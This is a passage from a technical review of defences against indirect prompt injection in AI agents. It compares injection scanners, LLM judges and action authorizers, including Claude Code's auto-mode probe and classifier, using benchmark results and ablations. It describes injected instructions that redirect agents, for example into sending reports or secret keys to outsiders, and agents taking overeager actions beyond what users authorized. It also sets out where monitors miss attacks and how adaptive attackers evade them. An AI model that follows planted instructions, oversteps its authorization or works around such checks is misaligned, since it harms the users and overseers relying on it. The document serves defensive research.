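Liu also tested whether knowing the user's request would help, by giving two general-purpose language models the request along with each tool output. Each model had to answer whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. At 1% false positives, Qwen2.5-7B caught 57.4% of injections on AgentDojo and 54.3% on τ-bench, while Llama-3.1-8B caught 55.3% and 78.3%. Both did worse than Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender, which are more than twenty times smaller.

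Giving Sheltron, a small scanner, the user's goal as a separate input raised its false-positive rate on τ-bench from 4.4% to 69.7%, perhaps because its training hadn't prepared it for the extra text. Sheltron can accept this input, but its documentation doesn't describe using it this way.

A judge's accuracy also depends heavily on how its instructions are worded. Fomin tried four versions with Llama-3.1-8B. With the simplest, the model caught 11% of indirect injections with 1.4% false positives. When told to act as a security analyst, it caught 93% with 18.9% false positives, and it flagged 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless emails. Liu tried only one wording, so a better prompt might improve the results of the judges in that test.

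Judges and scanners both miss some kinds of injection, depending on the attacker's goal. BIPIA includes injections that ask the model to do an unrelated but harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, and every other approach caught at most 20%. These attacks may not lead to any call that an authorizer needs to refuse. A more serious gap for agents is that Sheltron caught only 16% of BIPIA's active code attacks, compared with 61% for the Qwen judge.

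### What replay leaves out

A replay follows the correct solution to each task, but a real agent may search in the wrong place, repeat a call or read files it doesn't need. Each extra output gives the scanner another chance to raise a false alarm, so blocked-task rates could be higher in practice. They could also be lower, because an agent that loses one output may find the same information elsewhere. Replay also can't show whether the agent would have followed an injection that the scanner missed.

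Replay tests also leave out the authorizer, so they measure d and F from the earlier formulas but not a₀, a₁, r₀ or r₁, the authorizer's rates with and without an alert. They also can't show whether the authorizer would stop the injections that the scanner misses. Sheltron's model card treats authorization as a separate step. It describes the scanner's output as a signal for policy and approval systems and adds that permissions still need to be enforced when the agent acts.

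The attacks are all static, and every AgentDojo attack in the test tries to make the agent take an action. Liu therefore treats the detection rates as upper bounds. The false-positive rates don't have this problem, because they come from text that contains no attacks.

Live data is messier than either benchmark's records, with full web pages, long documents and responses from many outside services. *PIShield* (2025), which introduces a competing scanner, reports extremely high false-positive rates for several others on long harmless documents. Replaying outputs saved from the agent's own work is the best way to find out how a scanner handles such material. Unlike the benchmarks' harmless records, these outputs may include a real injection, so someone has to read the flagged ones before counting them as false alarms.

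## Agent experiments: does the combination stop more injections?

A replay measures the scanner by itself. To find out whether its alerts help an authorizer, researchers have to run the same agent against the same attacks, and on harmless tasks, in four conditions: no defence, scanner alone, authorizer alone, and both. The difference in results between the last two conditions is the alerts' contribution.

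Papers on authorizers usually compare them with scanners instead of combining the two. Two experiments come closer to the four-way test. One removes the alert from SARA and runs the agent again. The other, from Meta's LlamaFirewall team, covers all four conditions but uses recordings of agents instead of live agents.

### SARA with and without its Probe

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* tested SARA against 3,528 attack instances from AgentDojo and 5,202 from AgentDyn. Each attacker goal appeared in four fixed wordings. The harmless tasks, 92 from AgentDojo and 141 from AgentDyn, ran three times each. The table gives the results with GPT-4o-mini as the agent.

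| Condition | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDojo: benign utility | AgentDojo: utility under attack | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDyn: benign utility | AgentDyn: utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 15.79% | 72.46% | 56.01% | 16.07% | 65.01% | 54.58% |
| AgentDojo's injection detector | 3.94% | 44.20% | 25.57% | 3.83% | 30.02% | 19.49% |
| SARA without the Probe and origin tracking | 3.37% | 67.39% | 62.05% | 3.02% | 56.50% | 53.21% |
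| All of SARA | 0.06% | 66.67% | 63.44% | 0.17% | 56.03% | 54.92% |

On AgentDojo, these rates work out to about 557 successful attacks with no defence, 119 with authorization but no Probe, and 2 with all of SARA. Authorization without the Probe achieved 79% of the reduction, and adding the tracked signal stopped nearly all the remaining attacks. On AgentDyn, the counts are about 836, 157 and 9, and authorization without the Probe achieved 82% of the reduction.

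The detector and the authorizer without the Probe stopped similar numbers of attacks, but the detector reduced benign utility by 28 percentage points on AgentDojo and 35 on AgentDyn, while the authorizer reduced it by only 5 and 8.5. Adding the Probe to the authorizer reduced the number of successful clean runs by two out of 276 on AgentDojo and two out of 423 on AgentDyn, which could easily be chance.

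The signal also seems to help more than adding a separate filter would. AgentDojo's detector let through 25% of the attacks that succeed with no defence, and the authorizer without the Probe let through 21%. If the two failed independently, running both would leave an attack success rate of about 0.8%, compared with 0.06% for SARA. Telling the reviewer what the outside text proposed may help more than a plain yes or no, though the Probe may also just detect these attacks better than AgentDojo's detector does.

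Two other ablations show how the signal reduces attack success. Keeping the Probe but removing the argument check's power to refuse a call raised attack success to 2.49% on AgentDojo and 2.73% on AgentDyn. This undid most of the Probe's benefit, so the record of proposed actions does little unless something checks recipients, amounts and other arguments against it. Removing only No-History-Promotion, the rule that stops a planted value from gaining legitimacy when it reappears, raised attack success to 0.65% and 0.75%, so that rule accounts for roughly a fifth of the signal's benefit.

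The ablations cover only GPT-4o-mini, but the full system also reduced attack success on AgentDojo with other agents. The rate fell from 33.28% to 0.62% with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and from 21.26% to 0.03% with Qwen3-32B. The weakest result was with Llama3.1-8B, where the rate fell only from 4.02% to 1.64%. That model starts from a low rate because it fails at so many tool calls that attacks often fail before they do any harm.

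### Why SARA's ablation is not a clean four-way test

The scanner-alone row tests AgentDojo's detector, not SARA's scanner, the Probe. The detector keeps flagged text from the agent, whereas the Probe only records notes, so it can't serve as a defence on its own. A different scanner could have scored much better in that row. *CT0* (2026), which introduces a language model for security work, tested several guards on an AgentDojo agent. Without a guard, the agent completed 23 of 32 harmless tasks, and 16 of 64 attacks succeeded. One guard model cut the successful attacks to 4 but also cut the completed tasks to 13. With another, only 2 attacks succeeded and the agent still completed 22 tasks.

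Removing the Probe also makes SARA review every side-effecting call, not just those that follow an alert. SARA then has less evidence but reviews more calls, so the 3.3-point gap on AgentDojo is the net effect of both changes.

The loss of coverage was probably tiny in this experiment. An unreviewed attack succeeds whenever it would have succeeded with no defence. Only 2 attacks succeeded against the full SARA system, compared with 557 with no defence. The Probe therefore left at most about 0.4% of those 557 attacks unreviewed, and at most about 1.1% on AgentDyn. If the loss was that small, the signal itself accounts for about 3.3 points, or slightly more.

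### LlamaFirewall's two layers

In *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) report all four conditions for one pair of checks: the scanner Prompt Guard 2 and AlignmentCheck, an LLM that compares the agent's latest action with the user's goal. They ran both checks over public recordings of ten models working through AgentDojo, with and without one fixed wording of the attack.

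| Condition | Attack success | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

Adding the scanner to AlignmentCheck stopped about two-fifths of the attacks that got past AlignmentCheck alone and lowered utility by 0.4 points. Adding AlignmentCheck to the scanner stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that got past the scanner alone and lowered utility by 4.3 points. As with SARA, the check on actions accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks, and the scanner reduced them further with little loss of utility.

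Here an alert from either check stops the run, so the formula for correlated misses applies directly. Prompt Guard 2 missed 43% of the successful attacks and AlignmentCheck missed 16%. If their errors were independent, the pair would have left an attack success rate of 1.2%. The measured rate was 1.75%, which implies a correlation of about 0.16 between their misses. That is lower than the median Yang found between two LLM judges, which fits the expectation that checks with different inputs share fewer mistakes. AlignmentCheck reads the user's goal, the agent's earlier steps and the latest action, but it doesn't read tool outputs directly.

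AlignmentCheck is only partly an authorizer. Like an authorizer, it checks actions against a request, and in a live system its alert would halt the agent. But its instructions are to assume an action is fine when in doubt and to flag only actions clearly unrelated to the goal. In the quarterly-report run, the extra email sends the report the user asked about, so AlignmentCheck might let it pass. ToolFence or SARA would check where the address came from.

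The scoring was also generous, because Chennabasappa and colleagues counted a successful attack in a recording as stopped if either check raised an alert at any later point. An authorizer has to refuse the email before it is sent, so the table shows how often the checks notice an attack, which may be more often than they would prevent one. The recordings are fixed, so they also can't show whether an agent would have recovered from a false alarm and finished the task another way.

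### Other attempts to isolate a signal

Some experiments vary the signal or the response to it without covering all four conditions.

A score doesn't help if its threshold is badly set. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) used a judge model to score each call an agent proposed and blocked calls that scored at or above a threshold, with 949 AgentDojo attack runs per condition. A lenient policy with a 7-billion-parameter judge blocked 12% of calls and cut successful attacks from 45 to 30, too small a change to rule out chance. Results varied widely between settings. In Slack tasks, successful attacks fell from 25 of 105 to 11, while in travel tasks the judge never scored a call high enough to block it. A different policy, with a 3-billion-parameter judge, did reduce attack success. The judge scored calls instead of tool outputs, but a scanner's threshold could fail in the same way.

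*The Agent Knew* (2026) derives its warning from the agent's internal states instead of the text. When a readout of those states suggests that the next call is unauthorized, a gate intervenes. With the open-weight model gpt-oss, the gate significantly reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo, even with eleven excluded runs counted as successful attacks. The experiment compared gated runs with ungated ones, so it shows that a triggered intervention can work but not how much the same intervention would achieve without the trigger.

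How a system responds to an alert can affect the user's task more than it affects the attack's success. AgentSentry cleans a suspect tool output and lets the agent continue. *AgentSentry* (2026) compared this with blocking in an ablation on AgentDojo's office tasks. No attack succeeded under either version, but blocking lowered utility under attack to 55.36%, below the undefended agent's rate. Cleaning and continuing saved 207 runs that blocking would have lost. *AgentVisor* (2026) found a similar pattern with another defence. Utility under attack was 13.33% when the system only blocked and 66.67% when it removed the injected task and continued with the user's. Removing AgentVisor's taint check, which looks for calls triggered by outside content, raised the success rate of indirect injections to 13.33%.

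Some published figures for combined defences rely on an assumed scanner detection rate, not a measured one. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) estimates how often an attacker succeeds within ten attempts against several stacks of defences, assuming that the scanner catches 60% of injections. Its estimate for the detector stack is 86.5%, down from 99.8% under an earlier assumption. The paper acknowledges that its conclusion about the detector depends on the assumed detection rate.

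### What authorizers achieve in their own tests and in reruns

How much the alert helps also depends on how many attacks the authorizer misses, and reports of that number vary widely. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* reran ClawGuard and AIRGuard on its own test set, so its results can be compared with those reported by the tools' developers.

AIRGuard (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the user's task or a trusted policy authorizes each action, and also estimates the action's risk. The risk estimate can make the verdict stricter but can't permit an action that the task doesn't cover. This follows the rule that extra evidence may only narrow permissions. Qin and colleagues tested AIRGuard on AgentTrap, which hides attacks in skills and helper files, and on DTAP-150, a set of tasks in finance, law, coding and similar fields.

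| Authorizer | Who tested it | Benchmark and agent | Attack success, no defence | Attack success with the authorizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawGuard | Its developers | AgentDojo, five models | 0% to 3.1% | 0% |
| ClawGuard | SARA's developers | AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% | 4.5% |
| ClawGuard | SARA's developers | AgentDojo, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 33.3% | 7.0% |
| AIRGuard | Its developers | AgentTrap, four models | 13.2% to 63.7% | 3.3% to 9.9% |
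| AIRGuard | Its developers | DTAP-150, four models | 7% to 27% | 1% to 6% |
| AIRGuard | SARA's developers | AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% | 13.3% |
| AIRGuard | SARA's developers | AgentDojo, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 33.3% | 27.0% |
| ToolFence | Its developers | AgentDojo, Qwen3-max | 21.2% | 0% |
| ToolFence | Its developers | AgentLAB, Qwen3-max | 76.3% | 29.4% |

The two sets of results for ClawGuard are compatible. Its developers, Zhao and colleagues, used 194 AgentDojo scenarios and recent models that resisted most of the attacks unaided. Only about 14 attacks succeeded across the five models without a defence, so ClawGuard's perfect score means it stopped those 14. The developers also refused every call that would normally go to the user for approval, which is the strictest possible setting. In the other set of results, the agents were more vulnerable, and ClawGuard stopped 71% to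 79% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

AIRGuard's results are harder to explain. In its developers' tests it usually removed more than two-thirds of the successful attacks, but in the reruns it removed less than a fifth. The benchmarks differ a lot. AgentTrap's attacks often need the agent to run a script, which AIRGuard can refuse outright, while AgentDojo's attacks mostly misuse ordinary tools such as email and payments. AIRGuard also has to map each framework's tools to AIRGuard's own list of capabilities, and a poor mapping could weaken it. DTAP-150 isn't a pure test of indirect injection, because half of its malicious tasks are harmful requests from the user.

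Reruns are not a neutral standard either, because the people who run them have competing systems. Their results can also differ widely, as they do for MELON, a defence that repeats the agent's step with the user's task hidden to see whether outside text alone produces the same call. On AgentDojo, MELON stopped 95% of otherwise successful attacks in the SARA paper, which used GPT-4o-mini, and 61% in the ToolFence paper, which used Qwen3-max. The gap could come from the agent model, the implementation or both.

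The SARA paper's reruns didn't include ToolFence. Li and colleagues report that, in their own tests, ToolFence stopped every AgentDojo attack with all four agent models and lowered benign utility by about 2 points with the two models in their main table. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into a gate on tool calls, also reports that none of 288 AgentDojo attack runs succeeded, though the gate lowered benign utility by 8.3 points.

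If the authorizer alone already cuts attack success to zero on a benchmark, adding an alert can't lower it further, even if the alert would help against other attacks. Static AgentDojo attacks are now too easy even for some scanners. PromptArmor, for example, uses an LLM to clean suspicious text before the agent reads it. In the ToolFence paper's tests with Qwen3-max, it held attack success to 0.8% with nearly the same benign utility as ToolFence.

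The same two defences differ much more on harder benchmarks. On AgentLAB, where an attacker spreads the injection over several records in a long task, PromptArmor left attack success at 60.3% and ToolFence at 29.4%. Combining them could help most there. If the two failed independently, adding PromptArmor to ToolFence would lower attack success to about 23%. But a series of plausible records may well get past both, and Li and colleagues did not test the two together.

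Qin and colleagues put the AIRGuard policy in GPT-5.4-mini's prompt without enforcing it. On DTAP-150, this reduced attack success only from 22% to 17%, compared with 4% when AIRGuard controlled the calls. Enforcement lowered benign utility by 11 points, while the prompt did not lower it. The experiment tested a written policy rather than a scanner's alert, but it suggests that putting a warning in the model's context would be a weak substitute for passing a flag to the authorizer.

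### How well newer models resist by themselves

The SARA ablation used GPT-4o-mini, and LlamaFirewall's recordings come from models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Models from 2026 are much harder to redirect with the standard attacks. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed none of the 194 AgentDojo injections even without a defence, though the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5 followed between 1.5% and 3.1% of them.

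For such models, a defence can make results worse on this kind of test. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested two 2026 models on 20 pairs of banking tasks and attacks. Without a defence, neither model followed an injection, so the paper's authorizer, which allows payments only to known recipients, had no attacks to stop. But it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, and benign utility fell from 100% to 80%. Spotlighting, a technique that marks outside text as untrusted, led one of the models to make the attacker's payment in two of the 20 cases. With so few cases, these attack counts are only rough estimates.

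Models that resist familiar attacks can still follow instructions that an attacker plants elsewhere, such as in skills or tool descriptions. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against undefended models on benchmarks that plant instructions in these two places.

| Model | SkillInject (skills) | MCPTox (tool descriptions) | AgentTrap (skills and helper files) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.8% | 35.6% | Not tested |
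| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2% | 9.6% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | Not tested | Not tested | 63.7% |

The first two columns come from Zhao and colleagues and the last from Qin and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted nearly every attack in one set of skills but followed more than a third in another, so a low rate on one benchmark is weak evidence of a low rate on another. A scanner that reads only tool outputs would miss most of these instructions, because the agent loads skills and tool descriptions by other routes. ClawGuard lowered GPT-5.4's rates to 6.0% and 12.8%.

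Open-weight models can also remain vulnerable to ordinary AgentDojo attacks even when told not to obey instructions in tool outputs. In *The Agent Knew*, attacks on models given this instruction succeeded 7.7% of the time with Gemma-4 and 26% of the time with gpt-oss.

The alert prevents fewer successful attacks when the agent itself follows fewer injections. On AgentDojo, the tracked signal in SARA stopped about a fifth of the attacks that would have succeeded with no defence. If that share held for an agent that follows 1% of injections, the signal would prevent about two successful attacks per 1,000 attempts. The share may not hold, because the injections that fool a strong model are likely to be subtler, and so may also be harder for a scanner to recognize.

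### When the attacker adapts to the defence

All the rates so far in this section, except AgentLAB's, come from attacks written without the particular defence in mind. An automated attacker refined AgentLAB's attacks and then froze them. SARA's 3,528 AgentDojo instances are also less varied than their number suggests, so a defence that recognizes one instance of a wording will probably recognize hundreds.

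Scanners can be much less effective against adaptive attacks. *ROPE* (2026), a paper on another defence, tested several scanners on AgentDojo against an adaptive attack. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, Prompt Guard 2 lowered attack success only from about 53% to about 50%, whereas it had removed more than half of the successful attacks in LlamaFirewall's recordings. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks defeated most of the published defences they tried, including many that had reported attack success rates near zero.

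For SARA, it matters which part the attacker learns to evade. The full system beats the version without the Probe only while the Probe keeps catching attacks. Let m be the share of otherwise successful attacks that get past the Probe, and suppose the review works as well as before on the rest. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate would then be

15.79% × m + 0.06% × (1 − m).

This equals the 3.37% of the version without the Probe when m is about 21%. On AgentDyn, the break-even point is about 18%. If an attacker could get past the Probe more often than these break-even rates, SARA would be safer without the Probe, reviewing every side-effecting call.

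## What deployed agents do with alerts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has both a scanner and an authorizer, but it handles an alert very differently from SARA. In its auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's riskier tool calls in place of the user. Willison reported the launch on 24 March 2026 in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans in August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

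### Where the alert goes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes separate checks on what the agent reads and what it does:

1. A tool returns a file, a web page, the output of a shell command or a response from an outside service. A probe on Anthropic's servers scans it before the agent reads it.
2. If the content looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning. The warning tells the agent to treat the content as suspect and to go back to what the user asked for. The agent still reads the whole result.
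3. The agent proposes its next call. Fixed rules allow some calls immediately, including file reads, searches and edits to files inside the project.
4. Most other calls go to a model called the transcript classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Claude Code removes the tool outputs and the agent's own prose.
5. The classifier allows or blocks the call. After a block, the agent receives the reason and can look for another approach.

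The warning goes into the agent's context, and this description includes no step that passes it to the classifier. Auto mode therefore combines two of the earlier designs by warning the model and otherwise keeping the checks separate.

Suppose Claude Code has tools for email and a shared drive and is running the quarterly-report task. The probe flags the document, so the agent reads the planted line together with a warning. If the agent still proposes the extra email, the classifier judges that call as it would if the probe had found nothing. It would probably block the email, because the user named only Alice and the default rules cover sending internal data to outsiders.

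Some tool calls, such as edits inside the project, skip the classifier. If planted text leads the agent to make a harmful edit there, only the warning and the agent's own judgment can prevent it. Anthropic accepts this because users can review such edits through version control.

An agent can also hand part of its work to a subagent, a second agent with its own context. The classifier reviews the subagent's actions before the main agent reads the subagent's report. If the classifier finds a problem, Claude Code still delivers the report, with a security warning at the top. Here too, the main agent receives the alert as advice about text it is going to read.

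### The case for keeping hostile text from the classifier

The main argument for the separation is security. Hostile text can manipulate an LLM reviewer as well as an agent, but an attacker can't directly address a classifier that never receives tool outputs. The attacker can still influence the classifier through the calls the agent makes, but those calls have to look acceptable next to the user's request.

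Anthropic also argues that the classifier rarely needs the missing text. In its example, a file contains an instruction to send the project's secret keys to a web address "for validation". The classifier doesn't see the file, but it can still refuse the call because the user never asked for anyone to receive those keys. Removing the agent's prose has a similar purpose, since an agent might claim that the user had implicitly approved an action, and the classifier might accept that claim.

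Anthropic compared several inputs for the classifier. Adding tool outputs and the agent's messages made it worse at catching overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. The classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions when given only the tool calls, but it then also blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

These are good reasons to withhold the text of a tool output, but they don't apply to a bare alert, because a flag reading "injection suspected" contains no words from the attacker and adds almost nothing to the transcript. Anthropic's comparison doesn't settle whether to withhold alerts, since it tested whole tool outputs on cases with no attacker. SARA's ablation is evidence against withholding them, because its reviewer stopped more attacks when it had a record of what outside text had proposed.

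The only reasons to withhold the alert itself are the two drawbacks already described. False or deliberately triggered alerts could make the classifier refuse legitimate calls, and the classifier might treat the absence of an alert as a sign of safety. Allowing alerts to narrow permissions but never widen them would address the second problem but not the first.

### What the classifier can't check

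Without tool outputs, the classifier loses most information about where the details in a call came from. In Anthropic's example, a call refers to "job abc123", which the user never named, and the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the identifier in a query result or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for resistance to injections.

The lack of an alert matters more when an attacker supplies a value for something the user did request. In the ToolFence paper's bill example, auto mode's classifier would receive a request to pay a bill and a payment to some account number, but it couldn't check whether the number came from the bill or from the attacker's message. It could block all such payments, which would make the agent useless for the task, or allow them and rely on the probe and the agent to reject the attacker's message. An alert about that message would be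 useful evidence because the call itself doesn't show where the account number came from.

Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, though not the tool outputs. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code now sends the classifier the project's CLAUDE.md file, which holds standing instructions for the agent, but leaves out read-only lookups such as file reads and searches. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code also checks the state of the repository and sends the result to the classifier. In many sessions, Anthropic's server now reviews the calls instead, and the documentation's description of what the classifier sees does not cover those reviews.

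This extra context seems to help. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a repository is public. Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. So an authorizer can benefit from facts that the application establishes, without reading untrusted text. A scanner's alert could be another such fact, although it is less reliable than a repository's public or private status.

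### Connecting the two layers with a hook

Developers can pass an alert to the classifier themselves. Claude Code can run a developer's own program, called a hook, after a tool returns a result. The hook can attach a short note in a field named classifierContext, which goes to the classifier and not to the agent. The example in Anthropic's documentation is a note about where a query's output came from. A hook could presumably also run a scanner and report that the scanner flagged the output.

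Several limits would weaken such a note:

- The classifier treats notes from ordinary hooks as unverified context.
- Claude Code discards notes about file reads and searches, because the classifier's transcript leaves those calls out. An alert about a report that the agent read from disk would never arrive, while one about a database query could.
- The notes for one call can't exceed 2,000 characters in total.
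- Developers shouldn't copy untrusted text into a note, so it should contain a fixed sentence and not the flagged passage.

A stricter arrangement would store the alert and consult it before each later call, as SARA does. A hook that runs before each call could check for a stored alert and, if there is one, either deny the call or ask the user. But according to Anthropic, when a hook in auto mode asks the user, the user's answer normally replaces the classifier's verdict. The user could then approve a call that the classifier would have blocked, as with ai-tool-guard's order of checks. Denying the call would prevent this, but every false alert would then make extra work for the user.

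### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first contained real tool calls from its own employees. The second contained overeager actions from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The third contained synthetic attempts to send private data to outsiders, many of them disguised.

| Test set | What the figures measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
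|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The classifier works in two stages, starting with a fast filter that answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the filter flags a call, the same model evaluates it again with step-by-step reasoning. The classifier blocks a call only if both stages flag it, so adding the reasoning stage can only lower the number of blocked calls, both harmless and dangerous.

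The reasoning stage clears about 95% of the harmless calls that the fast filter wrongly flagged, or roughly 810 out of 850. It also wrongly clears about 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the exfiltration attempts that the filter had caught. That looks like a good trade for an agent that makes hundreds of calls, especially when most are harmless, but it would be a worse one for a system that makes a few irreversible payments.

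The 17% corresponds to about 9 of the 52 actions, and with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but treated weak evidence of consent as sufficient. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. The classifier might make the same mistake with an injected call that resembled something the user had asked for in general terms.

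Anthropic reports that in a later test, auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands (89%). All of these figures describe the classifier. The overeager actions involved no attacker, and the synthetic attempts test only whether the classifier recognizes a harmful call, so they don't measure how well the probe recognizes the text that led to it. The figures therefore help estimate the authorizer's error rates in the earlier formulas, but not the scanner's detection rate.

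Anthropic nevertheless claims that its two layers "compound", because an attacker has to get past the probe and then make the agent propose a call that the classifier labels safe and in line with the user's request. The argument is reasonable, and the two layers are less likely to make the same mistakes because the classifier doesn't receive the planted text. But the post contains no ablation, so it doesn't show how many attacks the probe stops that the classifier would have let through.

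### What the probes add

Later documents include measurements of the probes. Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on testing and safety, with each major model. For the July 2026 card on Claude Opus 5 and the September card on Claude Fable 5.1, the security company Gray Swan used Shade, an automated attacker that learns from repeated attempts. The table shows attack success rates per attempt, with 200 attempts in each scenario. All the models used extended reasoning, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

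| Card | Setting | Model | Without probes | With probes | Successful attacks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | Coding, 40 scenarios | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 78% |
| September | Coding, 40 scenarios | Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 85% |
| July | Coding, 40 scenarios | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 70% |
| July | Computer use, 14 scenarios | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 28% |
| July | Computer use, 14 scenarios | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 1.46% | 35% |

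The probes help a lot in coding and much less in computer use, where the agent works through a graphical interface. The comparison is clearest for Opus 4.8, because it was about equally vulnerable in both settings without the probes. The two cards' coding results aren't comparable. For Opus 5 without probes, Anthropic reported a rate of 0.56% in July and 2.68% in September.

Persistent attackers still often succeed when probes are used. Anthropic reports that, with 200 attempts per scenario, Shade succeeded at least once against Fable 5.1 in 18 of the 40 coding scenarios with probes, compared with 31 without them. Gray Swan had trained Shade against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged, so these results may understate what an attacker could do by adapting to the current probes.

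The rates reveal something about how often the probes raise an alert. Let q₀ be the chance that the agent carries out an injected instruction when it has no warning, and q₁ the chance when it has one. Let d be the probe's detection rate and a the share of injected calls that the classifier allows. The attack success rate is then

((1 − d)q₀ + d·q₁) × a.

The value of a is the same with and without an alert, because the classifier doesn't receive the alert as input. With no classifier running, a is 1, and the probes remove a fraction d(1 − q₁/q₀) of the successful attacks. This fraction can't be larger than d, so the 78% for Fable 5.1 implies that the probes flagged at least about 78% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

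The 28% for Opus 4.8 in computer use is harder to interpret, because the probes may have missed most of the attacks, or they may have caught them and the agent carried on despite the warning. Passing the alert to the classifier would help only in the second case, since a missed attack produces no alert. The published rates don't separate the two cases, so they can't show how much auto mode loses by keeping its alerts from the classifier.

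### Both layers under attack

The July card also reports a test of the probes and the classifier together, on agents that use a web browser. Professional attackers wrote injections for 129 simulated environments, and each attack was tried ten times.

| Model, with extended reasoning | Attack success without safeguards | Attack success with auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
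| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |

For Opus 4.8, auto mode reduced the number of successful attempts from about 400 to one. This is strong evidence that the whole system stops attacks of this kind, but it doesn't show how much each layer contributed. If the classifier missed 5.7% of the injected calls, as it did in the synthetic exfiltration test, the classifier alone would leave an attack success rate of about 1.8%, and the probes would account for the rest of the drop. If it missed fewer, the probes might have added almost nothing. Running the classifier without the probes would show how much they add.

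Anthropic writes that the layers "fail independently" because one acts on incoming data and the other on outgoing actions. Checks with different inputs probably share fewer mistakes, as LlamaFirewall's results suggested, but the browser test doesn't measure how correlated the two layers' mistakes are. The attacker's account number in the bill example could get past both layers, since a message that only states a number contains no instruction for the probe to detect.

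In August 2026, Anthropic published results from a test it commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs. The test ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, using attacks developed against an older model, Opus 4.7. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But auto mode had almost nothing to stop, because the newer models' average attack success rate without any safeguards was only 0.09%, or less than one success in 720 attempts. That same month, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported on a small demonstration by an outside researcher who claimed to get past auto mode in most attempts. Willison later agreed that it wasn't a classic prompt injection.

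## What a false alert costs when it blocks, delays or asks a person

When PIGuard flags the harmless message "Password updated.", the consequences depend on what the system does next. In the AgentDojo task that Liu replayed, a user asks the agent to change a password and pay a bill. Suppose the agent changes the password first, and PIGuard raises the alert before the agent pays the bill.

| Response to the alert | What happens next | What the mistake costs |
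|---|---|---|
| Stop the task | The password has changed, but the bill stays unpaid | A half-finished task |
| Drop the output | The agent doesn't learn whether the change worked | Missing information and perhaps a repeated call |
| Warn the model | The agent reads the message with a note that it is suspect | Usually little, though the agent may hesitate to continue |
| Have a model review the payment | The reviewer probably allows it | Extra computation and a short wait |
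| Refuse the payment and let the agent continue | The agent looks for another way to pay | A retry, or the task if there is no other way |
| Ask the user about the payment | The agent waits for an answer | The user's time and attention |

### Losing the task or part of it

Liu counts the task as lost whether the system drops the output or stops to ask a person, but the two responses have different consequences here. A scanner reads a tool's output only after the tool has run, so a false alert on a confirmation comes too late to prevent the action. If the system stops after the agent has changed the account's password but before it has paid the bill, the user has to work out which steps the agent finished.

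If the application only drops the message, the agent may carry on and pay the bill, or it may assume that the change failed and try again. Setting the same password twice does no harm, but an agent that repeats a payment call because it lost the confirmation could pay twice.

A developer can reduce this risk by replacing the flagged text with a fixed message that the call succeeded and the scanner withheld the output. The program that runs the tool can usually detect whether the call succeeded without relying on the flagged text. This works for confirmations but not for lookups. If the scanner flags the bill itself, the agent still needs the amount and account number.

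### What a retry costs

Claude Code's auto mode limits the disruption from a wrong refusal by letting the agent continue. When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the refusal as the tool's result, with the reason and an instruction to find a safer path without working around the block. Anthropic describes the effect of a false positive as "a single retry".

After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and brings in a person. In an unattended run there is nobody to ask, so it ends the process.

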